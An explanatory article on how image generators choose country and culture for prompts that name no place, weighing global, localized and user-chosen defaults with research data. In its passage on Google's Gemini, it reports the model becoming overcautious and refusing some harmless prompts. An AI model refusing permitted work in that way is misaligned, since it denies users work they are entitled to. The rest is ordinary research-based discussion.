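# Global, localized or user-chosen defaults for image generators

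## What an image generator shows when a prompt names no place

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Familiar examples are OpenAI's DALL·E models, their successor ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen and the openly published Stable Diffusion. Prompts are often short, which leaves most of the picture open, including details that depend on country and culture. For those details, the companies that run these generators can give everyone the same default, vary the default with the user's location, or let users choose their own.

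A picture generated from the prompt "a wedding" has to show details that a writer could leave out, such as the clothes, the building and the guests' faces. The bride could wear white, red or gold, and the couple could be standing in a church, a registry office, a hotel ballroom or a courtyard hung with marigolds. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI*, a blog post about DALL·E's pictures of people, reports that "wedding" produced a bride in white and a groom in a tuxedo, and "holiday" produced Christmas scenes.

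A prompt that names a thing or a person but no country, culture or ethnicity is an unmarked prompt. The term comes from the linguistic concept of markedness, in which one category is treated as normal and needs no label while the others carry one. An American speaker calls a local wedding "a wedding" and one in Osaka "a Japanese wedding". If most of a generator's training material comes from people who talk that way, "a wedding" will tend to produce an American one, and a user in Osaka will have to add "Japanese" to get a picture of a wedding that is ordinary there.

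An image generator's default is the distribution of pictures it produces for a prompt that names no place. It is a distribution because the same words give a different picture each time. Suppose one system responds to "a wedding" with a white gown and a church 95 times in 100, while another does so 40 times and spreads the other 60 pictures over dozens of countries. A single picture from each could look identical, and only a large batch would show the difference. A screenshot of one odd result is therefore weak evidence of a default, and the number of pictures a study collected matters.

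The distinction also affects what users can expect from a default. Population-proportional sampling, for instance, would choose each country in proportion to its share of the world's population. That could be even-handed across a million images of weddings, but a user who generated one image would still see a wedding from only one place, and about a third of the time that place would be India or China.

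Defaults can be narrow as well as skewed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published with the model's release, noted that the model could produce very similar pictures for the same vague prompt unless a language model rewrote the prompt first. Rewriting also adds variety. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for developers who use DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's cloud, warns that one original prompt may lead to many image variants.

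### Where the default comes from

An image generator can default to showing weddings in churches without any single engineer deciding that it should. This default builds up over several stages, and a company can intervene much more cheaply at some stages than at others.

An image generator learns what words look like from enormous collections of pictures and their captions, scraped from the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced images in three of the standard English-language collections to countries, using 20 everyday subjects such as houses, kitchens, roads and wedding dresses. They had a language model pick out any place mentioned in a caption, look it up in a geographical database and assign a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 percent of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93 percent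 of the countries it should have.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48 percent of captions that mention a place, Africa for 3.8 percent and South America for 1.8 percent. In Re-LAION, the largest English collection of its kind that the researchers studied, a country's frequency correlates much more strongly with the total size of its economy (0.84) than with its population (0.26). For eight of the subjects, such as hotels, cars and beaches, the researchers could also compare captions with real-world counts, and about a third of countries appeared at less than two thirds of their true share.

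More than half of all the captions mention no place, and the share is far higher for some subjects. In Re-LAION it is 83 percent for kitchens and about 85 percent for living rooms, but 20 percent for flags. These captions matter most for a prompt that names no place, because they pair a word such as "kitchen" with a picture and no location. Nobody has a reliable count of which countries those kitchens are in, because the captions contain no clue and web collections have no verified locations for checking a guess made from the picture. The 48 percent figure covers only the labelled minority. People probably leave the place out when they take it for granted, so the unlabelled kitchens could be even more American than the labelled ones, but that is a guess.

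The mix of places varies greatly with the language of the captions. South America's share rises from 1.8 percent in English captions to 26.4 percent in Spanish ones, and Japan is the most common country in Japanese captions. A generator trained on both English and Spanish captions may therefore produce different images for *una boda* than for "a wedding", even if nobody designed a regional default.

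Tuning on human preferences comes next. Usually, people choose the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, and the model is trained to make pictures like the chosen one more often. If these people share an idea of what a lovely wedding looks like, the default will drift toward it, even if they only meant to reward good lighting. There is little public evidence about this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. It does not give the countries those people live in or explain how their judgements affect what the model draws.

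Prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt out of sight before the image is made, also shapes the result. OpenAI introduced it with DALL·E 3 in 2023. ChatGPT added details to vague requests, and the image model received only the longer version. If the language model turns "a wedding" into a paragraph about a couple on the steps of a stone chapel, the way training captions depict weddings has little effect on the image. Microsoft told its developers that they could neither turn revision off nor customize it. Revision also has its own biases. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) found that in three commercial systems, revised prompts for the United States were more similar to revised prompts with no country than those for any other country were.

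Prompt revision is also the stage at which a company can most easily choose a default on purpose. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced that when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender ("firefighter", for example), the system would aim for people who better reflected "the diversity of the world's population". With DALL·E 3, OpenAI pursued this through its instructions to ChatGPT, which rewrote users' prompts. Testers' pictures of people had come out mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the instructions to ask for more varied descriptions. It also tried adding a second rewriting model, which scored 75 to 77 on its internal test of the behaviour it wanted, against 64 for the tuned instructions alone, but launched without it because of the delay and complexity.

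In the same document, OpenAI described a tendency toward "a Western point-of-view" in the model and said its default for depicting people might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". It mentioned helping users customize the behaviour as one way forward.

The last influence is context about the user. In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into the chat model itself, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the image generator "can use everything it knows". That may include earlier messages in the chat. If someone asks about caterers in Jaipur and then types "a wedding", the prompt names no place, but the earlier messages do. A product may also hold a locale, which is the region and language it assigns to a user based on a profile, an IP address or the interface language. Nothing technical prevents a company from passing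 the locale to the rewriter along with the prompt.

The default is easier to change than it would seem from the caption statistics, because it can be set in the prompt rewriter. Adding a line of instructions there takes an afternoon, whereas rebalancing billions of training pictures is slow and expensive. The line could tell the rewriter to vary the country, use the user's country or ask the user. The image model may still be unable to draw the country it is given.

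### What researchers have measured

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) reports a survey of 540 participants in 27 countries. The researchers showed each participant 80 pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, covering ten common nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Half came from prompts that named no country ("high definition image of a wedding") and half from prompts that named the participant's own country. Participants rated how well each picture reflected the weddings, roads or kitchens in their surroundings, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The researchers used trick questions, such as a picture of a mango presented as an apple, to exclude people who were clicking at random.

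When prompts named no country, the United States had the highest average score, 3.35, followed by India with 3.24. The other 25 countries all scored below 3. When the prompt named the country, scores rose by an average of 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, though the gains were uneven.

| Participants' country | No country in prompt | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
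| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Adding the country's name to the prompt barely improved the pictures for American participants, but took them from hardly recognizable to fairly good for Japanese participants. The difference is a measure of markedness, since people whose country isn't the default have to type more to get pictures that reflect it. The clearest case is DALL·E 2's houses, which scored 3.95 among Americans and Canadians and 2.09 among participants from everywhere else.

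India's second place is harder to interpret. For DALL·E 2 alone, Indians gave higher scores than Americans (3.44 against 3.24). Scores didn't correlate with income per head but correlated fairly strongly with population (0.64), and the researchers suggest that populous countries may supply more of the training pictures. But participants were asked about resemblance, and a picture of a beach or a road can resemble the local ones without showing that country. A high average over ten nouns could therefore come from a model that draws Indian weddings or from one that draws generic roads.

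The survey is limited evidence of what the models show by default, because it used only two pictures per model for each noun when no country was named, far too few to describe a distribution. The prompts that named a country also asked for a "typical" example, so that word may account for some of the gain. The researchers tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but crowdworking platforms have few members in poor ones. Nigeria and Bangladesh had two responses each, Ethiopia and Egypt had none, and South Africa is the only African country in the results. The people whom the defaults probably fit worst are mostly missing, so the average of 2.39 may overstate how well the models do.

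In *Partiality and Misconception*, presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of small samples by generating 81,000 pictures. They grouped countries using GLOBE, a large research project that had sorted them into ten cultural clusters, such as Anglo-Saxon, Confucian, Nordic and African. They chose the three most populous countries in each cluster and nine subjects, from food and clothing to festivals and mythical figures. With DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, they made 40,500 pictures from prompts that named one of the 30 countries, and trained image classifiers on them to tell the countries apart. They then made another 40,500 pictures from prompts that named no country, and used the classifiers to sort these by country.

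Each cluster's share of the images varied by model, and there was no single American default. DALL·E 2 leaned Anglo-Saxon, with about 24 percent of its images in that cluster. Its Nordic share was 14 or 25 percent, depending on which of two classifiers sorted the images, though the region has well under one percent of the world's people. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had only 3 or 4 percent of its images in the Anglo-Saxon cluster and more than 40 percent in the Eastern and Latin European clusters combined. All three models underrepresented the same clusters. Averaged over the models, the cluster that the study labels South-East Asian appeared at 16.5 percent of the rate its population would warrant, and the African cluster at 47 percent. Poorer clusters tended to be less represented relative to their populations.

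The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the European tilt. They asked for "a special [subject] from a country", which is not quite what someone who just wants a picture of a dress would type. The researchers also tried "traditional" and noticed that countries with long histories then appeared more often. The classifiers add uncertainty because they had to assign every picture, however generic, to one of the 30 countries, and they were trained on the same models' pictures of those countries. The two classifiers sometimes disagree widely. One put 23 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's output in the Confucian cluster, while the other put under 9 percent there. The finding about neglected regions is more reliable than any single percentage.

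The study also used population share as a benchmark, on the view that a fair model's output should match the world's demographics. This is a view about what the default should be, and a reader could accept all the paper's measurements and still reject that view.

Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that name a culture, which bears on whether a better default is available. Trained annotators compared pictures of 752 objects, such as particular garments and dishes, with real photographs. Depending on the model, between 44 and 57 percent of the objects scored below the midpoint of the scale. In a common failure that the researchers call patchwork, the model adds a national emblem, such as a flag, to an otherwise generic scene. Patchwork was more common for Canada than for any other country in both versions of Stable Diffusion, even though Canada is close to the centre of the training data.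 In version 1.5, it appeared in 47 of 50 pictures of Canadian clothing.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a more recent paper by a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. The prompts covered 36 subjects in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, each in a traditional version, a modern version and one that specified neither. The researchers compared the results with images from prompts that named no country.

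Their measure of how close two countries are takes a few steps. First, a model called CLIP converts each picture into a long list of numbers, such that similar pictures get similar lists. Working on one generator at a time, the researchers compress each list to two numbers and sort the pictures into clusters of lookalikes. For each country they then compute the share of its pictures that falls in each cluster. This gives every country a profile, p for one and q for another, and they compare the profiles in two ways. One is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the profiles have the same proportions. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each profile lies from the midpoint between them:

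JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. JSD is zero for identical profiles. The final score is the harmonic mean of the cosine and 1 − JSD, averaged over the five generators:

h = 2 · cos(p, q) · (1 − JSD) / (cos(p, q) + (1 − JSD))

The pair with the highest score, 0.892, was the United States and the prompts with no country. In the example pictures, the "bride and groom", chefs and farmers are nearly interchangeable whether the prompt specifies the United States or no country.

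The scale gives high scores even to sets of pictures that most people would call different, so 0.892 does not mean "89 percent American". If one country's pictures fell into three clusters in proportions of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and another's in proportions of 30, 30 and 40, the formula would give them about 0.84 (with logarithms to base 2). Comparison with other pairs is more informative. China and Korea scored 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864, so images from a prompt with no country are about as similar to images from an American prompt as Chinese images are to Korean ones. The American pair's first place means little by itself, because its confidence interval (0.844 to 0.931) overlaps almost entirely with that of China and Korea (0.835 to 0.932). The study covered only six countries, so it could not test whether images from bare prompts are closer still to those for Canada or Germany.

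The result is persuasive because it hardly varied between the five generators. Even Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced American-looking pictures by default, which suggests the cause is shared training material more than the developer's home country. In a second test, the researchers scored each picture by whether it was closer to a model's "traditional" or "modern" pictures of the same subject. In all five generators, American pictures and pictures from prompts that named no country leaned modern by similar amounts, while the other countries' averages stayed near zero with few exceptions. The default therefore affects the period shown as well as the place. For example, a prompt for a farmer that names no country is more likely to produce a picture with a tractor.

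*Exposing Blindspots* also tested whether editing could correct a finished picture. The researchers told each model's editing version five times in a row to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. Seventeen experts, each rating only their own country, scored the results for image quality and cultural representation on 5-point scales. Scores fell sharply for most models. FLUX.1's fell by 63 percent for Nigeria and 69 percent for the United States, while Stable Diffusion 3.5's fell by only about 10 and 8 percent. Since scores fell as much for American pictures as for Nigerian ones, most of the decline seems to come from repeated editing rather than the culture depicted. Even so, a user who got the wrong country from one of the models with sharp declines would have done better to start again with the country in the prompt.

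All of these measurements concern open models or old ones, and most people use neither. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the September launch post for the company's newer image model, reports output of more than 3 billion pictures a week across ChatGPT and the company's developer service. Neither the post, nor that model's system card, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, gives figures for which countries appear when a prompt names none. Both cards report at length on safety filters, with results from thousands of prompts written to provoke violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden pictures, but tests like these would not detect a wedding set in the wrong country. OpenAI wrote openly about a Western point of view in its models in 2023, but these documents don't show whether its current models still have one. They may well have improved, since OpenAI describes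 version 2.0 as having much better knowledge of the world, but a model that can draw a Yoruba wedding accurately might still never draw one unless the prompt asks for it.

### Three policies

A global default is the same for every user, whatever its content. The American-looking output that *Exposing Blindspots* measured is a global default that nobody had to choose. Population-proportional sampling would also be a global default, as would a deliberately placeless style, if such a style is possible. Under a global default, users in Lagos and Lyon who type "a wedding" get images drawn from the same distribution, though the individual images may differ by chance.

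A localized default depends on the user's location or language, which the user declares or the product infers. The prompt "a wedding" would usually produce a Nigerian wedding for a user in Lagos and a French one for a user in Lyon. Adobe's Firefly generator has applied a version of this idea to the appearance of people. Everyone with the same locale shares a default, and someone who travels or changes the interface language may get a different one.

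A user-chosen default is one the user knowingly sets, either once on a settings page or each time the system asks where a wedding takes place. It differs from an override, which is an explicit instruction, such as "a wedding in Peru", that replaces the default for one picture. Users can override the default under any of the policies. A user-chosen default also differs from inferred personalization, in which the system fills gaps in a prompt using data about the user, who has made no specific choice. If ChatGPT draws a Gujarati wedding because the user once mentioned a grandmother in Surat, the user has not chosen a default, even if the picture is just what they wanted.

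## The case for one default for everyone

With a global default, a prompt works the same way wherever someone types it. Suppose a teacher in Nairobi writes a worksheet that tells pupils to generate "a kitchen" and describe it, and a colleague in Toronto borrows it. Both classes get kitchens from the same distribution under a global default, but if the default depends on location, they do different exercises and the teachers may not notice. Designers who swap prompts with clients abroad would have the same problem, as would anyone making pictures for an audience in another country.

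With one default for everyone, the company doesn't need to know anything about the user. It has no reason to look up an IP address or guess at anyone's background, so it can't guess wrong. Someone without an account gets the same default as a customer of five years.

Outsiders can check a single default fairly easily because the one they test is the one everyone gets. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) compared Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 using four prompts that mean roughly the same thing: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 images per prompt. Face-analysis software classified 94 percent of the people in Google's images as women and 71 percent of those in OpenAI's as men. Wording made a big difference to GPT Image 1.5, which produced men 99 percent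 of the time for "a human being" and 28 percent of the time for "someone". An audit therefore needs several wordings, and even under a global default, users can't count on synonyms to produce similar pictures.

If one generator had a separate default for each of the United Nations' 193 member states, testing it in this way would take more than 300,000 images, and the auditor would have to pass for a user in each country. If the default also depended on people's chat histories, outsiders would have little chance of finding out what users in general were seeing.

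A global default can also show people more than their own surroundings. A generator that showed Finns Finnish weddings and Thais Thai ones would mostly show them what they already know, and some participants in community research have asked for a range of cultures instead. But a global default only has this advantage if it covers many cultures. If it made every wedding American, prompts would still give similar results across countries, users would keep their privacy and the generator would be easy to audit, but Americans would see nothing new and everyone else would see only one foreign culture.

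### Five things "global" can mean

The easiest global default is whatever distribution the training data happens to produce, which currently tends to look American. A company that keeps this default can say it imposed no view of its own, though that defence is weaker once the company knows about the skew, because keeping the default is then a decision too. The default is also accidental and may shift whenever the company changes its data.

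A composite average would blend the world's examples into one typical picture, so everyone who typed the same prompt would get nearly the same image. This is possible only for some attributes.

Population-proportional sampling keeps the examples separate and picks one for each image. Before each image, a company could draw a country at random, with a 17.8 percent chance of India and a 0.7 percent chance of Kenya, and pass the result to the prompt rewriter. Asking the image model for variety is less reliable. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) describes adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for Stable Diffusion. The people became more varied in some cases, such as software developers, but terrorists still had features that the researchers associate with Middle Eastern identity. The researchers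 suspect that the model treats "diverse" as different from a white American norm.

The weights for such a lottery are harder to choose than they seem. A company could count people, weddings or its own users, but none of those would make sense for the prompt "a ski resort". The weights would also need updating. INED's *Projections by countries*, a table from France's national institute for demographic studies, shows China's projected share of the world's population falling from 17 percent in 2025 to 6 percent in 2100.

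Equal weight per country gives each UN member state about 0.5 percent of the images. Tuvalu, which has 9,362 people according to Worldometer, would appear as often as India, which has 1.48 billion. This keeps small cultures visible, whereas under population weights only about one wedding image in 890,000 would be Tuvaluan. But equal weights also change the shares of whole continents. Europe has 9 percent of the world's people, according to the 2026 figures in INED's *All countries*, but 43 of the 193 member states, so it would get 22 percent of the images. Asia would get 24 percent, although it has 59 percent of the people.

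A deliberately placeless image avoids choosing a country. The rewriter could ask for two silhouettes or a map-style icon, which works well for a logo or a diagram. A realistic picture of a room is much harder to make placeless, because it has to show a particular floor material and window shape.

A test by Bianchi and colleagues shows how easily a picture can reflect a particular place without seeming to. For each of a range of household objects, they had Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures from a prompt that named no place, and more from prompts that named North America, Asia or Africa. They used CLIP to compute an average of the pictures for each continent, then found which average was closest to each picture from the plain prompt. North America was closest for all the backyards, 99 percent of front doors and armchairs, and 96 percent of kitchens. Europe wasn't among the options, so a European-looking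 door may have counted as North American. Even so, "a photo of a front door" doesn't specify an American one, and someone in Ohio would probably see nothing regional about the result.

### Why nobody can average a wedding

Age, height and lightness of skin can be measured on a scale, so a company could compute a world average for each by weighting every country's value by its population. Most of what makes a wedding recognizable falls into categories, which can't be averaged this way. If half of all brides wore red and half wore white, the average dress would be pink, which none of them wore, and there is no building halfway between a church and a courtyard.

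For things that come in kinds, the nearest equivalent of an average is the most common kind. If weddings were sorted by country, the most common kind would be Indian, so the "typical" wedding would be Indian every time, though 82 percent of people live elsewhere. Even where an average exists, it loses information. A generator that gave every adult the world's mean height and skin tone would be wrong about nearly everyone.

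Faces are a special case because they share a layout. Face Lab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* describes how software can warp each photograph in a set to the set's average shape and then blend the images. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) made composites from digitized male and female faces and asked adults to rate the composites and the originals. In three samples of each sex, the raters found the composites more attractive than almost all the faces that went into them.

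Later research casts doubt on both reasons a composite might seem a good answer to the prompt "a beautiful person", namely that it would please most people and that it would belong to no country.

Average faces tend to be attractive, but the most attractive faces aren't average. Debruine, Jones and colleagues, in *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*, cite a finding that exaggerating the features of very attractive faces makes them less average and more attractive. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, did not assume that averageness or femininity mattered. They had 40 white Western European men and 40 Chinese men each rate 1,950 randomly generated faces of young women from 1 to 9, then worked out which features raised each man's scores. In both groups, the attractive features lay more than 1.5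 standard deviations from the average.

The European participants preferred poutier mouths and skin that was darker and redder than average, while the Chinese participants preferred pointier chins, higher nose bridges and lighter skin. A composite of the two ideals would partly cancel the features that made each attractive. Personal taste explained about as much of the variation as the group averages did, so even a separate composite for each culture would miss much of what individuals prefer.

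According to *Locating attractiveness in the face space*, average features make a face more attractive only if they are average for the group the face belongs to, so a composite of the whole world may not be close to the average of any group. But the evidence is mixed. In *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, more average faces got higher ratings in only about half of the cultures, mostly European ones. It also cites earlier work in which Asian raters did not prefer composites of their own ethnicity to mixed ones. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* reports that people in Vietnam, South Africa and Colombia judged the averageness of European faces much as Europeans did. Earlier research had found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who had seen few European faces, could not do so.

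Even if everyone liked a composite face, every user who asked for beauty would get that same face. In practice, generators have produced something different and probably worse. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "an attractive person", the results clustered around blue eyes, pale skin and long, straight hair. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the people DALL·E 3 generated matched conventional ideals of beauty by default, and warned that this could play down cultural differences.

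### The odds of seeing your own country

Population-proportional sampling looks fair for the world as a whole, but it gives individual users long odds of seeing their own country. Write pᵢ for the share of the world's people who live in country i. If the generator's users are spread across countries in the same way, a randomly chosen user lives in country i with probability pᵢ, and the lottery independently picks that country with probability pᵢ. Adding up the chances of a match over all countries gives:

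P(own country) = Σ pᵢ²

With Worldometer's population shares for 2026, which use United Nations estimates, the sum is about 7 percent. India and China account for 6.1 of those 7 percentage points (0.178² + 0.170² ≈ 0.061). Users in other countries have an average chance of about 1.4 percent.

Generating more images raises the chance that at least one shows the user's home country. For n images, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of the generator's images that show that country. Some generators return four images at once.

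| User's country | Chance in one image | At least one in a grid of four | Images needed for an even chance | Grid with one image per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 54% | 4 | 30% |
| United States | 4.2% | 16% | 17 | 33% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 11% | 24 | 15% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 6% | 47 | 2% |
| Kenya | 0.7% | 3% | 98 | 4% |

The last column shows the effect of making each grid more varied by taking one picture each from Africa, the Americas, Europe, and Asia and Oceania combined, weighted by population within each region. This doubles an American's chance of seeing their own country and nearly halves an Indian's. Both rules are global and use population, so a company that accepted those principles would still have a lot to decide.

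Seven percent is low, but no global default can do much better. Whatever distribution a company picks, the chance of a match is a weighted average of the countries' population shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, India's 17.8 percent. Only a generator that always showed India would reach that figure. Always showing the United States would give a 4.2 percent chance of a match, and weighting all countries equally would give 0.5 percent. If a default is meant to show users their own surroundings, a global default does this badly, and its supporters need to argue that it has a different purpose.

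### Two attempts at a worldwide default

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to make its pictures of people reflect the world's diversity. The one figure it gave came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The figure compares users' opinions before and after, and OpenAI published neither rate. If it is a ratio of proportions, at most about 8 percent of the earlier answers can have been yes, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100 percent, but the later rate could have been almost anything.

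OpenAI's announcement included no comparison with actual population shares. A batch of images of American firefighters of several races would probably strike most people as diverse, but it would include nobody from the rest of the world.

The change also applied only to people. When Bianchi and colleagues tried DALL·E with these measures in place, prompts for occupations produced a range of skin tones, but everyday objects still looked most like the North American versions. They give only examples from the first page of DALL·E's results, which don't show how often this happened. The examples are consistent with a system that could vary the guests at a wedding but still set it in a church.

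Google's Gemini chatbot gained the ability to generate pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google paused the feature about three weeks later. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported on February 22 that the pause came after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" over misleading depictions of the race of historical figures. Gemini had, for instance, drawn America's Founding Fathers as Black and refused to depict white people.

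The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog, in Raghavan's examples, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

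Raghavan's first example also shows how narrow Google's idea of a range was. "Football players" could mean soccer players or American football players, depending on the country, but Raghavan discusses the players' ethnicity and doesn't mention which game they play.

In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) got similar results from Adobe's generator. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Adobe trains Firefly on stock and licensed images, so a peculiarity of Google's data can't explain the results. Albergotti blames the companies' efforts to avoid stereotypes, including hidden instructions to show a range of ethnicities, and the models' failure to distinguish cases where historical accuracy mattered more. Adobe replied that it hadn't built Firefly for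 photorealistic pictures of real or historical events.

These failures are weaker evidence against a global default than they may seem. The prompt "German soldiers in 1945" gives the country and the year, which leave little doubt about what most of the soldiers looked like, so the companies applied a default where none was needed. Albergotti expected the problem to shrink as models got better at understanding language, which seems right for Vikings and Founding Fathers. But prompts such as "a cowboy" or "Christmas dinner" will stay difficult, because they suggest a place without specifying one.

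Another of Albergotti's tests is more worrying for supporters of a global default. Albergotti explicitly asked Firefly for a comic-book character of an old white man, but only one of the four pictures showed one. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Choosing a country at random would give most users one they didn't have in mind, so it would be tolerable only if they could reliably get the country they wanted by naming it.

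Two years after Gemini's failure, neither Google's nor OpenAI's models came close to a worldwide default in Balestrio's test. The software classified 96 percent of the people in Google's images and 97 percent of those in OpenAI's as white. It put only 29 of all 3,200 people in its Asian or Middle Eastern categories. Such software can misjudge faces, but those errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Balestrio used the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently if they add their own instructions.

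### Someone's local default

Critics of global defaults argue that no default is truly global, and that companies give everyone somebody's local default. Bianchi and colleagues call this a "view from nowhere", meaning a particular point of view that passes as neutral. The term fairly describes a default that comes straight from the training data. It also applies to composites, because a composite of mostly European faces will look European. Placeless images have a milder form of the problem, since designers are likely to judge what counts as a plain kitchen or an ordinary door by the ones they grew up with.

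Sampling is harder to criticize in this way, because no single picture serves as the norm. If 18 in 100 wedding images are Indian and four are American, nobody who looks through a large batch will conclude that "a wedding" means either one. But most users don't look through a large batch. A Kenyan who generates one image and gets a Bavarian wedding sees only that it isn't set in Kenya, and could easily take Bavaria for the default.

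The same objection applies within a country. If a lottery picks India, the generator still needs a default for "an Indian wedding". If it always shows a rich Hindu family in Rajasthan, India's other regions and religions are left out, as Japan was before. A company could run a second lottery over states or communities, but at some point it would have to stop dividing them and use a single norm.

Sampling also changes who has to type more. Under an American default, everyone except Americans has to add a country to get a local wedding, while under population weights Americans usually have to add one too. Whether this is fairer depends on whose interests count. Population weights treat the people who might appear in the pictures equally, since everyone in the world has the same chance of being sampled. But they don't treat users equally, because an Indian user gets a picture of their own country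 25 times as often as a Kenyan user does.

A company would also care about where its customers live. If users are spread across the world as people are, sampling shows 7 percent of them their own country, compared with 4.2 percent for an all-American default. If half the users were American, the American default would show at least half of all users their own country, while sampling would do so for at most 11 percent. Switching to sampling would then be less convenient for most of the American users and would benefit the others little, unless they valued seeing the rest of the world.

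## The case for defaults that follow the user's location

Someone in Lagos who types "a house" most likely means a house like those in Lagos. A local illustrator given the same request would assume so, and would expect the client to say so if they wanted a house in Ohio. A localized default builds the same assumption into an image generator.

One argument for localized defaults is that they don't make people in some countries type more than others. Under an American-looking default, a Nigerian has to add "in Nigeria" to get a familiar house, while an American can leave the country out. With a localized default, each has to name a country only when they want a house from the other's.

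Sampling countries by population would treat these two users more alike, but mostly by showing both of them countries other than their own. Even the best global default would show fewer than one in five users their own country, a limit that doesn't apply to a localized default.

The user's location can also clarify what a word means. "Football players" almost certainly means soccer players when someone types it in Lagos, but probably not in Dallas. A picture of a banknote, a licence plate or a school uniform has to show one from a particular country, and the user's own country is usually the best guess.

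A Nigerian default suits the most people in Lagos as long as more of them want a Nigerian house than want one from any other single country, even if they aren't a majority. Suppose that of 100 people there who type "a house", 40 want a Nigerian one, 20 want an American one, 10 want one from another country and 30 don't mind. A Nigerian default suits 70 of them and an American default suits 50. Picking a country at random, weighted by population, suits only a few more than the 30 who don't mind.

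These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no survey of what people picture when they leave the place out of a prompt. The calculation is most likely to be wrong about the 30 who don't mind. They would accept an ordinary house from anywhere, but perhaps not one with a Nigerian flag on the roof.

Some users of Adobe's Firefly generator have argued for localization. In *Based on the location, the image variations are stuck at certain stereotypes* (2024), a thread on Adobe's support forum, a volunteer in California imagined living in Asia or Africa and wrote that it would be annoying to ask for two students holding hands and always get blond white people. In *AI reference and understanding of various cultures worldwide*, STIMA38825975z7ax (2024), a user interested in Kenyan images, complained that Firefly produced American money and buildings even when the prompt mentioned Kenya. The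 user suggested that Adobe either make Firefly follow prompts better or tailor it to users' locations.

### From a location to a picture

A localized default needs a location signal. The product can use the country in the user's account profile, the IP address or the language the browser requests. These signals can conflict. A Brazilian on a work trip to Seoul may have a Brazilian profile, a Korean IP address and a browser set to English, so the company has to decide which signal takes priority.

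The system then maps the signal to a region, which may be a country or something larger. Large regions are easier to maintain, but they group together places that look different. A single region for the Middle East, for instance, could give users in Turkey pictures of the Gulf. Language alone is a poor guide too, since Spanish would group Peru with Spain.

Next, the system has to use the region to change the picture, which it can do in two main ways. One is to add words to the prompt, so that "a house" becomes "a house in Nigeria" before it reaches the image model. This can affect everything in the picture, including the walls, the trees and the clothes of anyone standing outside. But the result depends on what the model associates with the country's name, which may be mostly clichés.

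The other way is to apply a regional demographic mix, which changes only the people. The system detects that a prompt involves a person, looks up how characteristics such as skin tone are distributed in the region, and picks a combination at random for each picture. Over many pictures, the people resemble the region's population. TubeGraph, a site with machine-written summaries of videos, describes an Adobe interview about a similar system, in which a "person detector" picks up references to people, often job titles such as "lawyer". A demographic mix doesn't help the user in Lagos who wants a house, because the prompt has no person in it.

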